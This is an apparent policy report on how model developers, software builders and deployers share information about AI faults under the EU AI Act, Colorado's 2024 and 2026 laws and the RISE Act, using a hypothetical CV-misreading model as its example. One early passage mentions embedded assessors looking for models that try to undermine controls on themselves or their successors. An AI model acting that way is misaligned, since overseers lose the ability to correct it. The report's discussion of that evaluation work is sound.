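Anthropic did not let the UK institute test its next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release. Ruberry (2026) reported the decision on 9 September in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. The institute had tested Mythos 5, and both models were restricted to selected US organisations, so the restriction alone doesn't explain the change. The timing suggests a link with the July incidents, but Ticong gives no reason from Anthropic. The Cabinet Office said the institute was still working closely with the company.

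Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test either company's new models. Voluntary access can disappear this quickly, even for a government body with years of experience and a record of finding serious flaws.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meanwhile promised private outside assessors "employee-like access" in September, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. OpenAI also published four areas for assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow. The principles include giving OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay protects users from attackers who read the reports, but leaves users unaware of the problems in the meantime.

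The first agreements followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. As Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains, they are looking for attempts by models to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.
- **METR** is to examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far.
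- **Transluce** has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

On paper, these agreements go well beyond what Charnock and colleagues found in January. Their periods of four months and six weeks are both longer than 20 business days. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as offering versions saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Goodfire's work on model internals involves the kind of access Apollo asked for in May. But much of this access is limited to particular questions or a single training run, so it is not level 3 access to OpenAI's models in general.

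This access is also narrower than an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. This could discourage the person with the most worrying information from coming forward. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

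Giving assessors access inside a company helps outsiders only if the assessors can publish what they find. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The company behind the loan assistant would then know that information was missing from the report, but not whether that information affected the model the company uses.

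## What the EU requires model providers to tell system builders

The company behind the loan assistant can rely on more than assessors' reports, because since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the companies that build on them. These rules mostly cover what a builder needs to know when it chooses and connects a model, and cover much less of what the developer learns later.

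### The documents a builder must get

The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires a developer to "draw up, keep up-to-date and make available" information for companies that intend to integrate its model into their systems. The information must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, enable them to meet their own obligations under the AI Act, and include at least the items in Annex XII.

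Most of the items in the Commission's *Annex XII* are things an engineer would need to connect the model to other software:

- the tasks the model is for and the kinds of system that can use it
- the acceptable use policy, licence, release date and methods of distribution
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the tools, infrastructure and instructions for integrating it
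- the type and origin of the data used in training, testing and validation, and how the developer curated it

The annex doesn't require developers to disclose test results, known faults or past incidents. It doesn't mention limitations either, although Article 53 does. A developer could therefore supply every item on the list and still fail to comply with the law. The software company would struggle to prove the failure, because it would have to know what the developer had left out.

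The bank has no claim under Article 53, which covers only companies that build systems. It depends on what the software company passes on.

Developers of open models are exempt if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models. Their statement, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, also warns that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. (The institute is a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology.)

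### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 53 doesn't set a format for the documents or a deadline for answering questions. The Code of Practice sets both for developers that sign it, and also covers access for outside evaluators. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

The Code includes the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* for recording information about a model. The form shows which items are for system builders, national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Developers should give builders their items without waiting for a request. Authorities get theirs only when the AI Office asks, and the request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary.

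The form largely follows Annex XII for builders and the longer Annex XI for authorities, according to Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. In outline, the two annexes divide the information like this:

| Information | System builders | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, licence and acceptable use policy | Yes | On request |
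| Architecture, size, input and output formats, means of integration | Yes | On request |
| Type and origin of the training data, and how the developer curated it | Yes | On request |
| Detailed account of the training process and the reasons for the main design choices | Not required | On request |
| How the developer tested the model, and the results | Not required | On request |

Punzi and colleagues, who are Italian academics and staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, argue that builders need the more detailed information to show that a high-risk system complies with the Act. They are right about the test results, but the case for giving every customer a full account of the training process is weaker, because some customers may be competitors and most could manage with less. The loan assistant's maker, for example, mainly needs to know how often the model makes mistakes on documents like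 the ones the assistant handles.

In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Transparency Chapter*, signatories promise to give builders additional information on request if they need it to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. Signatories must answer within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, and publish contact details for such requests. So the software company could ask how often the model misreads dates on scanned payslips and expect a reply within two weeks. The developer might reply that nobody has measured this, since the Code doesn't require the developer to run a new test.

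The developer may also hold back part of an answer. Both Article 53 and the Code protect intellectual property, trade secrets and other confidential business information, and anyone who receives the documentation must keep it confidential and secure. The chapter has no procedure for settling disputes over whether something is a trade secret.

Signatories must also update the documentation when relevant information changes, including when they update the model. They must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release, which could help a builder check what the developer had told it about an earlier version of the model. But the chapter sets no deadline for updates and doesn't require developers to tell existing customers about them.

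Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, distinguishes information that a supplier "pushes" to its customers from information that customers "pull" by asking. Pushing suits information the customer doesn't know exists, such as a change to the model that affects its risks, while pulling suits questions about the customer's own product or an investigation already under way. The Code requires developers to push the initial documentation, but builders may have to pull much of what comes later, and they can only ask about problems they suspect.

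### Duties for high-risk systems

The Act's rules go further for high-risk systems, which include software for recruiting staff and assessing credit. Most of the duties fall on the system builder, even when another company made the model.

A builder that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. Under the Commission's *Article 20*, it must also inform distributors and, "where applicable, the deployers". If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the builder must inform the authorities and investigate the causes together with any deployer that reported the problem.

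The Commission's *Article 26* covers reports from deployers. A deployer that suspects the system may present such a risk must stop using it and, without undue delay, tell the authority and either the builder or the distributor. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the builder, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the financial sector's rules on internal governance. That exception mentions only monitoring, so it probably doesn't excuse a bank from reporting.

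Serious incidents include:

- deaths and serious harm to health
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the Commission's *Article 73*, the builder must report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. It must report within 15 days of when it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, within 10 days if someone died, and within two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was a widespread infringement. The builder can send an incomplete report first. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

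The cause of a serious incident may lie in the model, which the builder can't inspect. Schnurr points out that Article 73 requires the builder to cooperate with the authorities but doesn't give the builder's suppliers an equivalent duty to help. Their help depends on Article 25.

The Commission's *Article 25* requires a written agreement between the builder of a high-risk system and its suppliers. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the builder needs to comply fully with the Act. The version in force since 27 July 2026 explicitly lists AI models. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

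Article 25 is more specific about companies that turn a finished AI system into a high-risk one. If the bank's personnel department started using a general chatbot to rank job applicants, the bank would take on a builder's duties. The chatbot's original provider would have to tell the bank about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing, unless the provider had clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

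The Act explicitly requires disclosure of known failure modes when a company repurposes a chatbot, but leaves the details to a contract when a company builds on the underlying model.

### What developers must report after an incident

Neither the Act nor the Code gives model developers a duty like the builder's under Article 20. The nearest equivalent, Article 55, applies only to models with systemic risk. Their developers must track and document serious incidents, and report relevant information and possible corrective measures without undue delay. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 55*, the reports go "to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national competent authorities". The Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists the same recipients. Neither text mentions system builders or deployers.

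The Code adds deadlines and procedures. In the Future of Life Institute's summary of its commitment on serious incidents, a signatory must:

- send the first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity
- update the authorities every four weeks until it has resolved the incident
- send a final report within 60 days after that
- keep the documentation for at least five years

The reports cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective action. A signatory must also look for incidents in the media, research papers and incident databases, and give builders, users and others a clear way to report them. The commitment doesn't entitle builders to hear about incidents elsewhere.

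The Code's safety chapter mentions sharing information with builders only in its recitals. There, signatories recognise that cooperation with builders and others "may involve entering into agreements to share information" relevant to systemic risks. This wording permits such agreements but doesn't require them.

It makes sense to report to authorities first, because they can compare incidents across companies, and a detailed notice to thousands of customers could help attackers exploit a flaw before the developer has fixed it. These reasons justify delaying or shortening a notice to builders, but not withholding it. A builder can't repair the model, but it can switch off a feature or ask a person to check the results.

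Article 53 might still require some disclosure. A developer that discovers a serious limitation and leaves it out of its documentation is hardly keeping that documentation up to date. The developer could reply that Annex XII has no item for faults, and that Article 53 refers to companies that "intend to integrate" the model, not those that already have. The first reply is weak, because the annex is only a minimum and the article requires a good understanding of limitations. The second has more support in the wording, but it would oddly mean that new customers learned of a fault before existing ones. Even if both replies failed, the developer might comply by revising the documentation without alerting the software company, which might never reread it.

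The table shows the direction of each flow. The dates for Articles 20, 25 and 26 are those for recruitment and credit systems.

| From → to | What they pass on | Rule | Time limit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer → builder | Documentation and answers to questions | Article 53; Code | 14 days for answers, under the Code | August 2025 |
| Developer → AI Office and national authorities | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | Article 55; Code | 2 to 15 days, under the Code | August 2025 |
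| Builder, deployer or user → developer | Reports of incidents | Code | None | When the developer signs |
| Developer → builder | Whatever their agreement specifies | Article 25 | As agreed | December 2027 |
| Builder → deployer | News that the system breaks the Act | Article 20 | No fixed number of days | December 2027 |
| Deployer → builder and authorities | Risks and serious incidents | Article 26 | Without undue delay; immediately for serious incidents | December 2027 |
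| Builder → national authority | Serious incidents | Article 73 | 2, 10 or 15 days | Unclear |

### Which duties apply in December 2026

New general-purpose models have had to comply with the EU's rules since 2 August 2025. The Commission could start enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The EU has postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. AI systems that fall under the EU's product safety laws have until 2 August 2028, the date in the Future of Life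 Institute's copy of *Article 20*.

Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, but it covers only companies that provide high-risk systems. Their other main obligations start later, so the article may have little practical effect before December 2027. The Commission's guidance may not help model developers, since the law firm Latham & Watkins noted that the draft did not address their separate duty under Article 55.

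So for now the builder of a recruitment or credit system can rely on Article 53, on the Code if the developer has signed it, and on its own contract.

### A model that misreads CVs

Punzi and colleagues describe recruitment software in which a general-purpose model extracts information from CVs. The software then scores each applicant against the job description and draws up a shortlist for a recruiter. Extracting the information is difficult because CVs come in many layouts.

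Suppose a developer finds that its model reads two-column CVs straight across the page and attaches dates to the wrong jobs. An applicant who has worked continuously for ten years appears to have long gaps. A software company has built a recruitment tool on this model and a bank uses the tool, but neither company knows about the error.

| Who might tell whom | In December 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
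|---|---|---|
| Developer → software company | Must keep its documentation current and, if it has signed the Code, answer questions. No express duty to send an alert | The same, plus anything their written agreement requires |
| Developer → AI Office | Must report if the model has systemic risk and the error caused a serious incident | The same |
| Software company → bank | Only what their contract requires | Must tell the bank if it has reason to think the tool breaks the Act |
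| Bank → software company | Only what their contract requires | Must report risks and serious incidents |
| Software company → national authority | Unclear | Must report a serious incident, normally within 15 days |
| Software company → developer | Can use the Code's reporting channel | The same, plus anything their agreement requires |

The misreading alone is probably not a serious incident. It could become one if, for example, two-column CVs were more common in some countries and the tool unlawfully disadvantaged applicants from those countries. Someone would first have to notice the pattern, but the bank doesn't know about the misreading, and the developer, who does, doesn't see the bank's rejections.

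The weak point remains after 2027. The software company must warn the bank only once it has reason to think something is wrong, and the developer may be the only company that has such a reason. If the developer revises a document without telling anyone, the software company's strict duty to warn the bank may never take effect.

The software company can reduce this risk by testing the same CV in several layouts and asking the developer about any differences. Finding the cause may be harder. Schnurr notes that a builder using a model through an API typically can't see the supplier's logs. If the company bought access through a cloud host, it may have no contract with the developer and would have to send its questions through the host.

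The applicant is in the worst position. From December 2027 the bank must tell applicants that it uses the system, but no duty in the table requires anyone to tell them that the system misread their CVs.

### Whether contracts will supply the information

Before the EU adopted the Act, some people argued that it needed to impose duties only on the companies at the end of the supply chain. They reasoned that if a software company had to prove that its product was safe, it would buy models only from developers that gave it the information it needed. Developers that wanted its business would provide that information, and lawmakers wouldn't have to predict what each product required.

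The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) tested this argument against the terms of use of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five sold their services "as is" and disclaimed any warranty of quality, reliability or accuracy. They excluded liability for most kinds of damage and generally capped their remaining liability at $200 or less, or at what the customer had paid. Anthropic's terms went furthest, requiring a business that used its API to cover essentially any claim related to that use, even if the business had broken no rule. The institute argued that small companies would rarely have the bargaining power to change such terms.

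This was good evidence that customer demand alone had not produced enforceable assurances. But a developer that refuses to guarantee a model or accept liability for its faults can still publish a long list of them. The terms are also more than three years old, predate the Act, and can't show what developers offer in December 2026 or what a large customer can negotiate.

The final Act combines direct duties on developers with contracts. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that written terms pass information and restrictions down the supply chain, with each company adding its own. This works well for instructions that exist when the companies sign. Teichmann's two examples don't show that it works for later discoveries. One is the deployer's duty to follow instructions. The other is a policy that Article 53 requires developers to have, but that policy concerns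 copyright.

Article 25 should strengthen the builder's position from December 2027, because a developer that supplies a model for a high-risk system will have to agree with the builder on what information to provide. The AI Office can publish voluntary template terms for these agreements, but Punzi and colleagues found that it had not yet done so. They point to existing templates, including clauses drafted with the Commission's support for public buyers of AI.

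For the CV error, the software company needs a clause that requires the developer to send an alert when it discovers a relevant fault. Schnurr proposes that such agreements cover, among other things, how performance varies with different inputs, what might make it worse, and serious incidents in other companies' products that use the same model. Information about those incidents would be especially useful, because a builder can't discover them by testing its own product.

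Schnurr would also limit Article 25 to suppliers with a direct contract for the high-risk system. A builder that buys a model through a cloud host would then get its information from the host, which would have to obtain it from the developer under a separate contract. Developers would not have to negotiate with companies they have never heard of, but each extra contract adds a point at which a warning might not be passed on.

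Suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they had a contract for the high-risk system and their conduct showed that they had accepted the use. That seems fair to the operator of a search engine that an AI agent happens to consult. It is riskier for general-purpose models, because a developer could ban high-risk uses in its standard terms and leave customers to argue about what it knew. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The centre says those companies are not responsible for the contents.

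### The new Product Liability Directive

Liability can also give companies a reason to share information. EU member states must put the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. They must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume a defect.

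The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable along with the manufacturer of the finished product. A person injured by an AI product might therefore have a claim against both the software company and the model's developer. Neither could avoid the claim with an "as is" clause, because the directive doesn't let contracts exclude liability to injured people. Courts also consider instructions and warnings in deciding whether a product is defective. A manufacturer that controls a product's updates can be liable for failing to provide one needed for safety. These last two rules give developers a reason to warn about faults and fix them.

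However, the directive doesn't require a developer to notify anyone. It also protects individuals rather than businesses, so the bank couldn't use it to recover the cost of a bad hire. It usually wouldn't help the applicant with the two-column CV either, because neither financial loss nor discrimination is enough by itself for a claim.

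## Colorado's duty to notify deployers

Under the EU's rules, a developer that finds a fault in its model can often revise the documentation without alerting the companies already using it. Colorado's lawmakers have twice passed laws requiring developers to alert these deployers. The 2024 requirement covered discrimination that a developer discovered, but it never took effect. Its replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 and mainly covers changes to the product.

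Both acts concern AI used in "consequential decisions", such as whether someone gets a job, a loan or a home. Under both, "developer" includes the software company that builds a hiring tool and can include the company that trained the model inside it (called the "model developer" below).

### The 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law*, a developer would have had to notify the attorney general and the system's known deployers and other developers if its own testing showed that the system had caused discrimination or was reasonably likely to, or if a deployer credibly reported that the system had caused it. The notice would have been due without unreasonable delay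 and within 90 days.

A complaint from one bank could therefore have produced a warning for every other bank known to use the same tool. This would have helped a bank that receives few applications from a particular group and might not see enough rejections to notice a pattern. But the duty covered only discrimination, so it would not have required a warning about a model that misread two-column CVs and harmed every group equally.

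As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024) also required developers of general-purpose models to keep specified documentation, including a policy for complying with copyright law. Lawmakers dropped these duties before passing the bill. The signed act applied to a general-purpose model only when it was part of a high-risk system.

The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but lawmakers postponed it to 30 June. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, challenged it in federal court. On 27 April the court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer.

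Lawmakers replaced it within weeks. Senators introduced the new bill on 1 May and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official history, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The House passed it by 57 votes to 6, and the Senate passed the final version by 34 to 1.

xAI's case could still have affected the replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that the pending challenge might delay it. On 20 November, however, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January 2027 as the date for compliance.

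### The two acts compared

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring applicants.

| | 2024 act, never in force | 2026 act, from 1 January 2027 |
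|---|---|---|
| Who receives the documentation | Deployers and other developers | Deployers |
| What sets off a notice | Discovered or credibly reported discrimination | Material updates, substantial modifications, and changes to the intended use, limitations or risk mitigation |
| Who receives the notice | The attorney general, known deployers and other developers | Each deployer |
| Time limit | Without unreasonable delay, and no more than 90 days | "Within a reasonable time" |
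| General duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None in this act, but existing discrimination law still applies |

From January, a developer must give deployers:

- a general statement of the system's intended uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them
- its known limitations, including known risks and circumstances in which nobody should use it
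- instructions for using it, monitoring it and having a person review its results
- the information deployers need for their own disclosures to consumers

This is more useful to a bank than the EU's list for system builders, which leaves out known faults. But Colorado requires developers to disclose only known limitations and doesn't require them to test for others. Developers must also keep records for at least three years, including version identifiers, changelogs and the notices they sent.

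### When a developer must send a notice

A "material update" is a new version, patch or other revision that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to materially affect the system's results in a way relevant to its intended use. An update likely to affect the stated intended use also counts. The definition covers changes to model parameters, default settings and documentation. Routine maintenance, cosmetic changes and bug fixes don't count unless they have such an effect.

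If the maker of a hiring tool switches to a newer model that ranks applicants differently, that is a material update even if the screen looks the same to recruiters. A new logo is not a material update, but a small patch that corrects how the tool reads dates probably is, because it could change who makes the shortlist.

The developer may publish the details in public release notes, but it must also notify each deployer directly that it has published them. An email with a link would probably be enough.

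The act is less clear about whether a developer must give notice of a fault it has found but not fixed. If the tool has always misread two-column CVs, discovering the error doesn't update the tool. The best argument for requiring a notice is that the act also covers "changes to" a system's limitations. A developer must document known limitations, so adding a new one changes the list. On a narrower reading, no notice is required, because the limitation was there all along and only the developer's knowledge has changed.

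The broader reading fits the purpose of the act better. Under the narrower reading, a developer would have to announce a repair but could stay quiet about the fault until the repair was ready. Leaving the fault out of the documentation would still break the separate duty to disclose known limitations, but a bank that had already read the documentation might not learn of the addition. The 2024 act avoided this problem for discrimination by starting the 90 days at discovery.

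The phrase "within a reasonable time" lets the time allowed depend on how urgent the problem is. A reasonable delay for a change to default settings might be far too long for an error that is rejecting qualified applicants every day. However, developers can't tell in advance what delay the attorney general will accept, and deployers have no fixed deadline to cite when notice is late. A fixed maximum, like the old 90 days, would have made the longest delays clear violations without preventing faster notice.

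### What a developer may withhold

Developers may withhold trade secrets and information that state or federal law protects from disclosure, but they must tell the deployer when they do. This notice requirement appears in the clause about information for consumer disclosures, so it is unclear whether it also applies when a developer omits something else, such as a limitation of the system.

The attorney general's proposed rules would remove that doubt. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require a developer that withholds any required information to name the legal authority for doing so. The developer would still have to meet the disclosure duty without revealing the secret. For the CV error, it could keep its method of reading documents confidential but would have to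 say that two-column layouts cause mistakes.

### A hiring tool built on a general-purpose model

The recruitment software in the EU example scores a bank's applicants using what a general-purpose model extracts from their CVs. The software company sells the tool for hiring, so it is clearly a developer under the 2026 act. Whether the company that built the model also counts as one depends on what it knows and what it has offered.

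A company that makes a component counts as a developer if it designed, marketed, documented, configured or contracted the component for use in a covered system. The company is exempt if someone integrated the component into such a system without the company's "actual knowledge". A developer's duties to disclose and notify apply only to uses for which it marketed, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the technology.

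| What the model developer did | Likely result under the 2026 act |
|---|---|
| Sold API access on general terms and doesn't know about the hiring tool | Exempt |
| Banned consequential decisions in its terms, then learned from a support request that the software company uses the model for hiring | Probably no duty, because it never offered the model for that use |
| Knows about the tool, under terms that neither mention nor forbid hiring | Uncertain, because knowledge alone may not be enough |
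| Advertised the model for ranking job applicants, or signed a contract that covers hiring | Must provide documentation and notices |

The legislature used an "actual knowledge" test for components but a stricter one for material updates, which includes what a developer "reasonably should know". The test for components gives model developers a reason not to ask customers what they are building. The exemption makes sense for a company that has no idea anyone uses its model in hiring, since it can't describe how the model performs there. But a "should know" test would also have protected that company, while still imposing the duty on one that ignored obvious signs.

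The act also excludes chatbots that answer consumers' questions in ordinary language, as long as nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and their acceptable use policy forbids such use. This exclusion would probably not protect the hiring tool, because the software company has configured the model for such decisions. But it gives model developers a reason to ban that use in their standard terms.

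Even when the model developer has duties, the act may not get its information to the company best placed to use it. The developer's documents and notices go to deployers, such as the bank, so the software company between the developer and the bank has no express right to them. The developer may also struggle to notify banks it has never dealt with. In the EU, Article 53 requires developers to give information to the software company but not to the bank. Colorado's 2024 act named both groups as recipients.

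The August draft rules address this gap with duties for a "midstream developer", a company that puts a covered component into its own covered product. If its customers further configure the product, the company would have to take reasonable steps to obtain the component developer's documentation and make it available to them. The draft gives the example of an application that is built on other companies' large language models and that customers configure by adding their own data.

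This could help the bank, but the rule puts the burden on the company asking for the documents. It doesn't require an exempt model developer to supply them, and it mentions documentation but doesn't expressly cover later notices. It also cites the section on deployers' disclosures to consumers, presumably in place of the section on developers' documentation.

The act excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person and don't produce a score, recommendation or similar inference that materially influences the decision. If a recruiter read the extracted CVs without any scoring, the bank might have no right to a notice about the misread dates, even though an applicant could still lose the job because of them. Most of the act also doesn't apply to healthcare organisations covered by federal privacy law, except when they use AI in employment decisions. Insurers that follow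 Colorado's separate rules on algorithms automatically comply with the act in their insurance business.

Colorado gives a rejected applicant more than the EU rules would in the same case. Within 30 days, the bank must explain what part the tool played and how to request more information, including the tool's version number and developer. The applicant can ask to correct inaccurate personal data and get a human review where that is commercially reasonable. Either step might expose the false gaps in a CV even if nobody upstream had reported the error. But the bank has to pass on details such as the version number only if the developer has supplied them.

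### Dividing the fault

The 2026 act doesn't give applicants a new right to sue. If an applicant sues under existing state discrimination law, fault is to be divided between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed. The act doesn't make either liable for the other's share, although existing law may.

A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted, and the system materially influenced the decision. If the bank uses the hiring tool as advertised and the scores unlawfully disadvantage applicants from one country, the software company and the bank might share the fault. If the bank instead used software for planning staff training to reject applicants, its developer would not be liable under this section.

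Disclosure could affect how a court divides the blame. A bank that ignored a clear warning would have trouble arguing that the software company was mostly responsible, and a software company that hid a known limitation would have trouble putting most of the blame on the bank. The act doesn't list the factors a court should weigh, so this is only a reasonable expectation.

A contract clause is void if it makes either the developer or the deployer cover liability for the other's part in unlawful discrimination. This is a significant change from the usual terms of AI companies, which have often tried to pass such costs to customers. A clause can still make the deployer cover the cost of uses the developer never intended or contracted for, but only if the developer has first met its disclosure duties, which include documenting the system's limitations.

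### Enforcement and the unfinished rules

Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to disclose and notify. If a violation can be corrected, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to correct it before suing, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The act provides $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the work will need 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little staff time, the state will depend heavily on complaints, but a bank can't complain about a missing warning if it doesn't know it should have received one.

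The attorney general must adopt some of the rules before 1 January 2027. Ogletree Deakins (2026) reports that his office asked for comments on how to divide responsibility when deployers use other companies' tools, and on whether to specify what developers must disclose about known limitations. The August draft would require developers to disclose enough to give deployers a "meaningful understanding" of those limitations, and to list the types of decision for which the system is and isn't suitable.

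The August draft of the rules offered two tests of material influence, and Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* says the choice between them will determine whether the act covers some of the most common recruiting tools. A revised draft, released on 6 October, presumes material influence when the decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and the outcome matches that output.

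Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a recruiter might reject an applicant for independent reasons and happen to agree with the software. The objection is fair, but the employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information. In practice, the employer would have to keep records that prove this.

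Crenshaw's objection to another rule shows how much deployers depend on their vendors. The October draft would require a deployer to name the sources of personal data used in a decision, and would presume that the deployer knows which sources its vendor used. The Chamber says this may be impossible for companies with many vendors. A better rule would require the vendor to tell the deployer, since the vendor is more likely to know.

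### Whether the narrower law is better

Supporters of the change worried that the 2024 act would overregulate AI. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects this concern to the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay parts of its own AI law. The Colorado AI Policy Work Group set out the narrower approach in a March draft bill, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026). The draft removed requirements for impact assessments, risk management policies and reports to the attorney general, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*.

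A good practical argument for tying notices to product changes is that a developer knows when it has released a new version, but may not know whether a deployer's decisions amount to unlawful discrimination. That can depend on who applied, what the job required and how the recruiter used the score. The new notices also cover changes in accuracy unrelated to discrimination. Businesses still find the law burdensome, and the Chamber wants at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear.

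Consumer groups think lawmakers removed too much. In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other groups called for risk assessments before anyone uses these systems (*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America*, 2026). They also argued that giving companies 60 days to correct a violation does little for someone who has lost a job or home, because it has probably gone to someone else. They are right about past decisions, but a late notice could still protect the next applicant. The groups also asked for an end date for the correction period, which the signed act already sets at 1 January 2030.

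The strongest objection to the narrower law is that it dropped the duty to warn of discovered discrimination. Lawmakers could have removed the impact assessments and kept that duty, which would have required little of a developer until it found a problem. Now a developer that receives a credible complaint from one bank has no express duty to investigate it or forward it to the others. The other banks may not learn of the problem unless the complaint leads to an update or a newly documented limitation.

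### Protection from lawsuits in return for disclosure

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, would encourage disclosure by offering developers immunity from some civil lawsuits in return. The immunity would cover a system's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, used the system to serve a client.

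To qualify for immunity, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model and its testing, and a model specification, which sets out how the model should behave. It would also have to document known limitations and failure modes for professionals. It would lose immunity if it failed to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important failure. It could withhold trade secrets unrelated to safety if it justified the omission. Immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

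For newly discovered faults, this offer is clearer than Colorado's law. A developer that accepts it has a fixed time after discovering a fault to publish it, and publication reaches software companies as well as deployers. But a developer could decline the offer and keep its failures private. The offer is also worth little to a developer whose contracts already shift most of the risk to customers, or to one that expects few lawsuits.

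The bargain can also hurt clients. Once the developer has disclosed a failure, an injured client may have a claim only against the professional, who may not be able to pay or may not have been careless. That could be fair if the warning was specific enough to act on, but less so if the developer listed hundreds of vague failures and left a busy doctor to work out which ones mattered.

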